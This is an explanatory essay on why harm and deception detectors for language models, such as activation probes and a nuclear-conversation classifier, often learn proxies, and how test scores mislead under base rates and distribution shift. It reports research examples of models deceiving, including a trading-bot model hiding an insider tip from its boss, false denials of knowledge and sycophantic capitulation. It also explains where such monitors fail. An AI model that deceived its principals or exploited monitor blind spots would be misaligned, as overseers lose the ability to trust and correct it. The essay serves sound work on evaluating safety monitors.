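# Testing detectors that learn a correlated signal instead of the harm itself

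## What it means to train a detector on a proxy

A detector is a classifier, sensor or trained animal meant to raise an alert when a particular harmful thing, its target category, is present. It may screen conversations with a chatbot, listen for gunfire in a city or sniff luggage at an airport. Detectors usually learn a proxy, a signal that correlates with the target category in the training data, rather than the target category itself. A good score on the proxy may therefore not be good evidence that the detector can find the harm.

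Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. Its partner, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, which Anthropic's staff turned into the classifier. The classifier has to separate people who are working towards a weapon from people who are talking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, though both groups draw on the same physics and much of the same vocabulary. The indicators describe what weapons work tends to look like in a conversation, so a conversation can match them even if nobody in it wants a weapon.

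### How a probe learns

Many detectors of this kind are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the usual recipe. The developers collect texts and label each one harmful or harmless. They run the texts through the language model, which they leave unchanged, and save the activations from one layer near the middle. The simplest probe, a linear one, averages the activations over all the tokens of a text into a single list x and computes

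score = σ(w · x + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, over and over, until the score comes out near 1 for the texts with the harmful label and near 0 for the others. The penalty for a mistake grows with the probe's confidence in it. Averaging is only one way to combine the tokens: McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also try the single highest-scoring token and an average whose weights the probe learns for itself. Whichever version they choose, developers like probes because they are cheap. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra cost is the small classifier on top.

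Training fits the weights to whatever difference makes the two sets of text easy to tell apart, and nothing in this procedure refers to weapons or lies. A proxy can therefore come from the labels, the texts, or the difference that the weights happen to fit.

### Three routes by which a proxy enters

A developer can tell a language model to lie but cannot easily catch one lying without being told to, so probes for lying are often trained on instructed examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The training set consists of simple factual sentences, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the". Each sentence appears twice as the model's supposed reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The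 label records which instruction was given. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the training data doesn't show whether the sentence turns out true. An example labeled "deceptive" therefore need not contain a lie. The researchers hope that the instruction alone puts the model into something like the state it would be in if it meant to deceive, and that the probe learns to detect that state.

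Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use a stricter rule in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a study of what outside auditors of AI systems need. They count a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule requires an actual falsehood and some evidence that the model could have answered correctly. Still, every lie in the training set follows an instruction to lie, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly detect the instruction.

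In a broad sense, all labels are proxies, because no measurement exactly matches what people want to measure. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) accepts this but uses the word only for labels that differ in kind from the target, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the severity of the illness. This narrower sense is more useful because it leaves room to look for a better label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write the target and the proxy as separate variables: Y*, what people care about and cannot observe, and Y, the label that a model learns to predict instead. Re-arrest stands in for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. An instruction to lie stands in for a lie in the same way.

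A proxy can also enter through the training texts, when a developer has the right label in mind but lacks cases to apply it to. According to Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, the training data for probes that monitor deployed language models are almost always synthetic. The developer gives a language model a definition of the category, and perhaps an example, and asks it to write conversations that do and do not belong to the category. The model may have no information about the traffic that the probe will later monitor.

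McKenzie and colleagues made the training set for their probe in this way. The probe was meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which an AI system's answer could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the examples, and its early ones relied too heavily on particular words to signal how high the stakes were. A probe could have learned those words instead. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and write the users' messages afterwards, and they used a word-counting classifier to find and discard examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the stakes. This filtering removes the cues that somebody thought to check for, but the remaining conversations are still one model's imitations of what people write.

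Finally, a detector may learn an incidental cue even when the labels are right and the texts are genuine. Suppose the harmful requests in a training set all begin with "How to" and the harmless ones are trivia questions. The wording then separates the two groups as well as the harm does. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with the requests "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread". Only the first is dangerous, so a detector that flags both has probably learned their shared form.

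The fix depends on how the detector came to learn a proxy. Better labels won't stop it from relying on an incidental cue, for example, and more varied wording won't fix a probe trained only on "lies" that the model was instructed to tell. A single detector can have all of these problems at once.

### Why developers settle for proxies

Developers train detectors on proxies mostly because examples of the harm itself are scarce, not because they are careless. Attempts to develop a weapon with a chatbot's help are hopefully very rare, and Checkervarty observes that labelled conversations are scarce for exactly the concepts people most want to monitor.

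Secrecy and privacy made the shortage worse in the nuclear case. The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic presents these prompts as test cases. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that they were also used for training. If so, the classifier was trained on invented prompts and then tested on more of them.

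Some target categories are hard to label even with the full record. Axios points out that an AI company can have trouble telling a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. The two differ in intent, which the chat may not reveal.

Deception by an AI system is harder still to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. To apply that label with confidence, a developer would have to know what the model believes and what its goals are. In one test, a language model plays a stock-trading bot, trades on an insider tip and then hides the tip from its boss. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone, since it may take the scenario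 as fiction and simply be playing its part. Anyone can check whether a model was instructed to lie, however, and I suspect that is the main appeal of using the instruction as a label.

### How to read a test result

To measure a detector, a developer runs it on cases with known labels and counts its correct and incorrect classifications. Suppose the test contains 1,000 conversations, 50 of which belong to the target category.

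| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target category | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the target category, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of target cases that raise an alert, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 40 of 59, or about 68%.

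Readers can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. In this table, 2% of the harmless conversations raise an alert, but 32% of the alerts are false. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.1%, but a detector that never raised an alert would reach 95%.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. A probe gives each case a score, and the developer sets the threshold the score must reach to trigger an alert. With a higher threshold, the detector might catch 30 of the target cases and wrongly flag 5 of the harmless ones. The detection rate would drop to 60% and the false positive rate to about 0.5%, while precision would rise to 86%. Researchers therefore often fix one figure and report another. For example, McKenzie and colleagues report the detection rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is 1%.

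AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random target case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The test above contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. In 40 × 931 = 37,240 of them, the target case is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it, which is the right order. In 10 × 19 = 190, the order is wrong. In the remaining 10,070, both cases fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anything from about 0.78 to 0.996. Conversely, an AUROC alone is not enough to work out how many alerts will be false at the threshold a developer uses.

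### Three kinds of deployment shift

These numbers describe the test set. A deployment shift is any difference between the cases developers used to train and test a detector and the cases it receives in use. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts these differences by what changes and what stays the same. In what follows, X is the input the detector receives, and Y is whether the case belongs to the target category.

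In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes between training and use, while P(Y|X), the chance that a given input belongs to the target category, stays the same. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter, which doubled the maximum length of a tweet in 2017. A program that counts favourable tweets about a politician would then have received longer ones, although what makes a tweet favourable had not changed. Kramár and colleagues faced a similar shift with probes for Gemini, Google's language model. They trained on short prompts because training on very long ones is expensive, but a probe in use has to handle both.

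The base rate, P(Y), can change while target cases and harmless cases each look the same as before, so that P(X|Y) stays the same. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes, but ordinary traffic is unlikely to divide so evenly. If only the base rate changes, the detection rate and the false positive rate carry over from the test, because each is a proportion within one class, but precision falls as target cases become rarer. González and colleagues add that it is difficult to verify in practice that only the base rate has changed.

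The link between proxy and target can change. González and colleagues use the term "concept shift" for a change in the boundary of the category itself, as when documents that used to be relevant to someone's search no longer are. An AI company causes concept shift for its own detectors when it rewrites its rules on what users may ask. A detector that has learned a proxy is also vulnerable when the target category keeps its meaning but the proxy no longer correlates with it. Goyal and colleagues include such a case for their lie probes, in which a user states a harmful intent and asks a question, and the model, without being told to lie, denies knowing an answer that it does know.

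### Neighbouring sources

The proxy can also appear where the target category is absent. A neighbouring source is a harmless source that carries the proxy and so sets off false alarms, as fireworks do for a gunshot sensor. For the nuclear classifier, nuclear engineering coursework and talk about the news are obvious candidates. Wang and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process", taken from an existing test set, which is a question about stopping a program but contains a violent verb. Kramár and colleagues consider computer attacks a particularly good subject for studying detectors because attackers' requests look so much like those of network defenders. Once developers know of a neighbouring source, they can draw hard negatives from it, which are harmless test cases chosen because they resemble the target category.

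Neighbouring sources also make the false positive rate less fixed than it appears in the table. Suppose that 30 of the 950 harmless conversations are nuclear coursework, and that they account for 15 of the 19 false alarms. As exams approach, the coursework triples to 90 conversations and the other harmless ones fall to 860. The detector and the base rate are unchanged, but there are now about 49 false alarms, the false positive rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and more than half of all alerts are false. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their shares change. If the developer's test set had contained no coursework, the same detector would have shown a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

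## What theory says about carrying a test score into the field

In the coursework example, approaching exams more than doubled the detector's false positive rate, even though the detector did not change. Elementary probability explains why, and shows how much of a test score depends on the proxy rather than the detector.

### How the proxy sets the error rates

Let Y = 1 mean that a case belongs to the target category and Y = 0 that it is harmless. Let S = 1 mean that the case carries the proxy, and let D stand for an alert. Now assume that the detector responds to the proxy and to nothing else. Among cases that carry S, it then raises an alert equally often whether they are harmful or not, and the same goes for cases without S. A false alarm can come from a harmless case with the proxy or from one without it, so the false positive rate is a sum of two parts:

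P(D | Y=0) = P(D | S=1) · P(S=1 | Y=0) + P(D | S=0) · P(S=0 | Y=0)

The detection rate has the same form:

P(D | Y=1) = P(D | S=1) · P(S=1 | Y=1) + P(D | S=0) · P(S=0 | Y=1)

Subtracting one from the other gives

detection rate − false positive rate = [P(D | S=1) − P(D | S=0)] × [P(S=1 | Y=1) − P(S=1 | Y=0)]

The left bracket measures how well the detector finds the proxy, and developers can improve it with more data or a better classifier. The right bracket measures how well the proxy separates harmful cases from harmless ones, which improving the detector does not change. A perfect detector of the proxy S has a left bracket of 1, but its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that carry S, so it fails if S is common among them.

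The simple formulas describe a detector that has learned only the proxy, and real detectors rarely fit that assumption exactly. A probe trained on instructed lies may pick up some trace of lying itself as well as the instruction. It would then raise alerts more often on real lies than on honest replies that follow the same instruction, and the formulas would need a separate P(D | S=1) for lies and for honest replies.

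### A worked example

In this invented example, a detector raises an alert on 99% of conversations that carry the correlated signal S and 0.1% of those that don't. In the laboratory, S appears in 98% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. The laboratory detection rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.001 × 0.02, or 97.0%, and the false positive rate is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99, or 1.09%. In the field, 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and S appears in 70% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones.

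| | Laboratory, half the cases harmful | Laboratory rates, 1 in 1,000 harmful | Field rates, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases with S | 98% | 98% | 70% |
| Harmless cases with S | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 97.0% | 97.0% | 69.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.09% | 1.09% | 5.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.2% | 1.4% |

In the middle column, only the base rate has changed. Of a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful and produce about 970 correct alerts. The other 999,000 are harmless and produce about 10,900 false alarms. When the proxy also weakens, correct alerts drop to 693 and false alarms rise to about 50,400.

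Working in odds separates the effect of a weaker proxy from the effect of rarer harm. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the rule doctors use to find the odds of disease after a positive result. They multiply the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The likelihood ratio here is about 89 in the laboratory and 13.7 in the field, so the weaker proxy cuts the odds that an alert is correct by a factor of 6.5. Lowering the share of harmful cases from one half to 1 in 1,000 cuts them by a factor of 999.

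Reporting the change in percentage points would hide this. If the developer balanced a sample of field conversations so that half were harmful, precision would still be 93%, and the weaker proxy would seem to have lowered it by about six points. At the real base rate, the same weakening removes five-sixths of the remaining precision. It also accounts for the whole fall in the detection rate, about 277 missed conversations in every million, which precision does not measure.

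A better detector of S would hardly help. One that never made a mistake about S would raise field precision from 1.36% to 1.38%.

When the harm is rare, a detector can be useless even if its proxy is sound. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts are correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alerts are correct. Axelsson expected that a security officer who got so many false alarms would learn to ignore all alerts. The detection rate affects the share of correct alerts much less. If the detector misses 30% of intrusions at the lower false positive rate, 58% of its alerts are still correct.

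### Small groups that cause most of the false alarms

Harmless traffic is a mixture of recipes, homework, computer code, talk about the news and much else. Suppose group k makes up a share w_k of the harmless cases and the detector wrongly flags a proportion f_k of that group. Then

false positive rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

with one term for each group. A group that makes up 1% of harmless traffic produces more false alarms than the other 99% together as soon as its own rate is more than 99 times theirs. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, a rate of 10% in that one group is enough. A neighbouring source can easily reach that, because most of its cases may carry the proxy.

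One such source could explain the whole rise from 1% to 5% in the worked example. Suppose S appears in 1% of ordinary harmless conversations, both in the laboratory and in the field, but the field also includes nuclear coursework, which the laboratory test left out. If 90% of that coursework contains S, it needs to make up only about 4.5% of harmless traffic for S to appear in 5% of harmless traffic overall. The coursework would then cause almost four-fifths of the false alarms.

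A developer can also use the formula to correct a laboratory figure by measuring f for each group, estimating the shares w from real traffic and adding up the products of f and w. This works only for groups that somebody has thought to test.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

A medical test can look better than it is when it is studied in too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned of this problem, known as spectrum bias, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They discussed two tests that raised early hopes and later disappointed doctors, one of them for carcinoembryonic antigen, a marker of cancer. They thought that studying a broader range of patients, and diagnosing them independently of the test result, might have prevented the early optimism.

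Usher-Smith and her co-authors illustrate the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 3%. Another study, in the general population, finds rates of 72% and 8%. A family doctor expects 10% of patients with coughs and sore throats to have a bacterial infection. The doctor would conclude that a positive result is right 78% of the time using the hospital figures, but 50% of the time using the population figures. The base rate is 10% in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from who took part in the studies. The doctor needs to tell infected patients from people with viral colds, and the orthopaedic patients are not much like people with colds.

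In medicine, too, neighbouring conditions can produce the signal a test measures. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention B type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure but that kidney failure and high pressure in the lungs can also raise. The harmful examples in a test set can also be too narrow. A pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. Similarly, a weapons classifier would look better if developers tested it only on blatant requests.

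A balanced laboratory test of a detector resembles a case-control study in medicine, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. UCSF's teaching chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* makes two objections to this design. The researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to recruit, so the study cannot show how likely a person with a positive result is to be sick. The study also tends to collect clear-cut cases, because it does not start with people whose condition is unknown.

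A change of spectrum doesn't always hurt. In one simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, moving a test from a high-risk group to a population where the disease is rarer lowered its detection rate but also its false positive rate, because fewer healthy people were near the borderline. By the same logic, a test set full of hard negatives will overstate the false positive rate in ordinary traffic.

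### How many clean cases a low rate needs

Suppose a developer runs a detector on n harmless cases and gets no alerts. The true false positive rate, p, need not be zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

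Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, call this the rule of three and credit it to the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series, or 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

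To support a claimed false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases without a single alert. If there is one false alert, the developer needs about 4,700 cases. Even if all of the 300 or so invented prompts for Anthropic's nuclear classifier had been harmless, zero alerts on them could not have ruled out a false positive rate of 1%. A rate of 0.1% is not a very demanding standard when the harm is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about half of the alerts are false for a detector with a 97% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. Establishing the false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 in Axelsson's example would take 300,000 harmless cases without an alert.

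The rule of three assumes independent cases drawn from the population that the claim is about. Three thousand prompts that a language model wrote from a dozen templates provide less information than 3,000 separate conversations. Even a random sample may include too few cases from a small group. If a neighbouring source makes up 1% of harmless traffic, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 cases of it. If the detector flags none of them, that only shows that it wrongly flags no more than about 10% of that source. Showing a rate of no more than 0.1% for nuclear coursework would require 3,000 pieces of nuclear coursework with none flagged.

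### A bound on the error in a new domain

Larger samples make a laboratory estimate more precise, but they don't say how far it carries over. Learning theory has a general result on this. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h from a family H (all linear probes on a certain layer, say), with plenty of labelled data from a source domain, here the laboratory, and only unlabelled data from a target domain, here the field. They prove that, with high probability,

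field error(h) ≤ laboratory error(h) + ½ · divergence + sampling term + λ

"Error" is the share of all verdicts that are wrong, and the laboratory error is what an ordinary test measures.

The divergence measures how much laboratory and field inputs differ, using only classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate in the laboratory and at some rate in the field. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Estimating it requires no labels. In practice, researchers approximate such divergences by training a classifier to tell laboratory inputs from field inputs. The better it does, the larger the estimated divergence.

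The sampling term accounts for the chance that the unlabelled samples are unrepresentative. It grows as the family H becomes more flexible and shrinks as the samples get larger.

Finally, λ is the lowest total error, laboratory plus field, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is small, at least one classifier in H works well in both places. If λ is large, none does, so training on laboratory data cannot be expected to find a good one for the field. Calculating λ requires labels from the field.

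The worked example shows how much the bound can depend on λ. Suppose H contains only rules based on S, and half the cases in both the laboratory and the field are harmful. The rule "alert whenever S is present" is wrong on 1.5% of laboratory cases, because 2% of the harmful ones lack S and 1% of the harmless ones carry it. S appears in 49.5% of laboratory cases and 37.5% of field cases, so half the divergence is 12 points. With unlimited unlabelled data, the sampling term vanishes. A developer who assumed that λ was negligible would expect a field error of at most 13.5%, but the actual error is 17.5%. No other rule based on S has a lower combined laboratory and field error, so λ is 1.5% + 17.5% = 19%, and the full bound is 32.5%.

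Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors consider small λ the most relevant case and expect the labeling rule to differ little between domains in practice. That expectation is reasonable for their example of a spam filter moving to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but it is in doubt for a detector trained on a proxy.

The bound applies to overall error, so, like accuracy, it can also hide missed cases when the harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, a detector can miss every harmful case and still meet a guarantee of 1% error.

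### Why unlabelled field data cannot show a broken link

An AI company can check its detectors against its huge supply of unlabelled conversations and spot new topics, longer prompts or a sudden rise in alerts. But it can't tell from these conversations alone whether the proxy still predicts the target, because that depends on both the inputs (X) and their labels (Y).

In the worked example, with laboratory rates and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, suppose that everyone with a harmful purpose learns to avoid S, so that it disappears from harmful conversations. If its share among harmless conversations happens to rise from 1% to 1.1%, S is exactly as common overall as before, and so are alerts. A chart of daily alerts would stay flat even though the detection rate had fallen from 97% to 0.1%.

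Even a visible change in the inputs can be consistent with very different levels of field performance. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, laboratory labels and field inputs determine its field accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also settles P(Y|X) in the field. Suppose a detector alerts whenever it finds S, which appeared in 98% of harmful and 1% of harmless laboratory cases, or 49.5% of a balanced set. S now appears in 2% of field conversations, and the same field data fit three explanations. If the shift is a covariate shift, a conversation with S is as likely to be harmful as it was in the laboratory, and precision stays at 99%. If it is a label shift, S still appears in 98% of harmful and 1% of harmless conversations, so about 1% of conversations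 must be harmful, and precision is about 51%. If the link between S and harm may have changed, precision could be anything.

More sophisticated methods have the same limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example in which laboratory cases and field cases alternate at tiny intervals along a line. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable, yet every laboratory case is harmless and every field case is in the target category. Covariate shift technically holds, because no point has two different labels, but a classifier that is perfect in the laboratory can be wrong about nearly everything in the field. A common practice is to give more weight to laboratory cases that resemble field cases. The paper also describes pairs of problems with the same available data where this helps greatly in one and does serious damage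 in the other.

Two recent experiments show that working monitors can miss a change in the link between inputs and labels. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a monitor for models that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set, and raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. When the researchers changed only the link between inputs and labels, the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value on nine of ten datasets, while the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) similarly tests a fraud-detection monitor by relabelling more and more cases until the recorded fraud rate falls from 3.6% to 0.2%. The monitor missed the change in all five periods. Since both experiments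 held the inputs fixed, any monitor that ignores labels would have failed them. The experiments confirm the theory but don't show how often real shifts take this form.

Many real shifts change the inputs too, and then unlabelled data can be quite useful. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of laboratory cases above it equals the classifier's laboratory accuracy. They then estimate field accuracy as the share of field cases above the same threshold. On various image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also note that the method must fail on some shifts.

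Labels from the field remove the ambiguity, and Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are needed in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Their procedure uses labelled field cases to set a separate threshold for each class that covers a chosen share of that class. With two classes, a target of 95% for each and an overall confidence of 95%, it needs at least 86 labelled cases per class. With fewer than 86 harmful cases, the only threshold it can guarantee is one that flags everything. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would have to label about 86,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 86 harmful ones. Labelling only the alerts would take far less work, but it would leave out the harmful conversations that the detector misses.

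## Held-out laboratory tests and the problem of their labels

Because labels from the field are expensive, most published scores for detectors come from held-out tests, in which developers train a detector on part of a collection and test it on the rest. A held-out test can show that a detector has done more than memorise its training examples, but not whether it learned the target category or a proxy. The score is also only as reliable as the labels.

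### The usual procedure

After collecting and labelling harmful and harmless cases, a developer splits them at random, say 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains the detector on the larger part. The developer usually uses some of the training cases to choose other settings, such as the language model layer and the alert threshold. The developer then runs the detector on the test cases and reports its accuracy or AUROC.

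Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) followed most of these steps in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, using probes for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 conversations in which a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it, and another 3,000 in which a user states a strong opinion and the assistant stays neutral. The user then pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. Two smaller language models, Gemma and Llama, wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled each conversation by whether the model had given in. The researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each dataset and balanced their average length so that a probe could not use length as a cue. On test conversations of the same kind as the training ones, the probes had AUROCs between 0.91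 and 0.98.

A human annotator independently labelled 100 of the conversations and agreed with GPT-5 on 88. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probes reproduce GPT-5's labels, and a person might disagree with roughly one in eight of them.

Choosing a detector's settings on the test cases inflates its score. A large language model has dozens of layers, and the layer with the best test score leads partly by chance. *Why2Speak* (2026), which uses probes to predict a model's decision to intervene, therefore picks the layer using only training cases.

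The developer's choice of score also matters, because a detector can rank cases well and still misclassify many of them. Aletheia's Quest was a July 2026 contest to build detectors for lies by language models. On one of its two datasets, the organisers' baseline detector had a mean AUROC, which measures ranking, of 0.961. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it did not flag, was only 0.821, probably because the threshold was in the wrong place.

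### Why a random split hides a proxy

Random splitting makes the test cases resemble the training cases in every respect, including the accidental ones. In the worked example above, the signal S would appear in about 98% of harmful and 1% of harmless conversations in both the training and test sets. A detector that has learned only S does as well on the test as it did in training.

A held-out test can even lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. Suppose one detector alerts whenever S is present and is right on 98.5% of a balanced laboratory test. Another recognises the harm itself and is right on 95%. A developer who goes by the test score will choose the first. In the field, where S is a weaker sign of harm, the first detector is right on only 82.5% of a balanced sample, while the second stays at 95% if the harm looks the same there.

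A similar problem arose with Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly wolves and try to mislead the rest. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public remarks from 150 games between language models. A classifier that saw only the text told the wolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, where guessing would give about 51%. Some players on the villagers' side have special roles, such as the seer, who can check one player's identity each night. The same kind of classifier told these players from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although the two groups are allies. Players with different roles have different things to talk about, and the classifier could use this in both comparisons. Cui and colleagues therefore do not count the 88.1% as evidence of a deception detector.

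They also split the data by remark, so remarks from one game could land in both the training and test sets. A classifier might then score higher by using details peculiar to that game. Holding out whole games would prevent this. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, does something similar with XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos sorts the prompts into eight groups by type, trains a probe on seven and tests it on the eighth, repeating this until each group has been held out once.

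Holding out groups breaks correlations that exist only within a group, but not one that runs through the whole dataset. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset with such a correlation. Three language models answered factual questions, once under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant and once under an instruction to adopt one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so the prompt alone predicts the label perfectly, however the data are split.

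The researchers then removed the link by placing both answers after the persona prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, this lowered the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.438 for a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest. A probe that uses activations from the model's answer to "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. A third probe, whose training data paired true and false answers to the same prompt, hardly changed (0.906 to 0.901).

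An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank lies as more honest than true answers, so losing a helpful cue cannot fully explain the result. After a persona prompt, the true answer disobeys the prompt, so the probes may have scored obedience as honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with simple questions, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. They ran the probes on a right answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4.

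### Checking against the surface of the text

An easy way to look for a proxy is to train another classifier on only the words of the prompt. Tsatsos counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and trains a classifier on these counts, of the same kind used on the activations. Other versions use pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, or just the length of the prompt. The best of these classifiers is the baseline that the probe has to beat on the same test cases.

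*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both a text classifier and a baseline that always gives the most common label.

The rule matters most for behaviour that leaves traces in the text. Word counts have done well on some sets of harmful prompts, and they might also separate the conversations that Baez and colleagues used, because a model that gives in to a user normally does so in words. If word counts came close to the probe's AUROC, a developer could detect sycophancy in these conversations nearly as well without access to the model's activations, and the probe's high score would be weak evidence that it had found an internal state of sycophancy.

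In other cases the activations clearly improve detection. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a probe that detects whether a text is positive or negative, against 0.83 for word counts. This gap makes sense because word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly. In *Why2Speak*, the probes beat the text baseline modestly before the model reasoned about its decision and by much more afterwards. However, this comparison somewhat favours the probes because the baseline used only the prompt, not the reasoning.

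A weak baseline can also make a probe look good. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of the word-count classifier for toxic language rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. Developers should therefore give the baseline all the labels they have.

A probe that easily beats word counts may still have learned a proxy. For example, a probe trained on instructed lies might detect only the instruction to lie, even if it can recognise that instruction in any wording, which word counts can't do. To find out, a developer has to guess which cue the probe relies on and then remove or reverse it, as von Klinski and colleagues did with the persona prompts.

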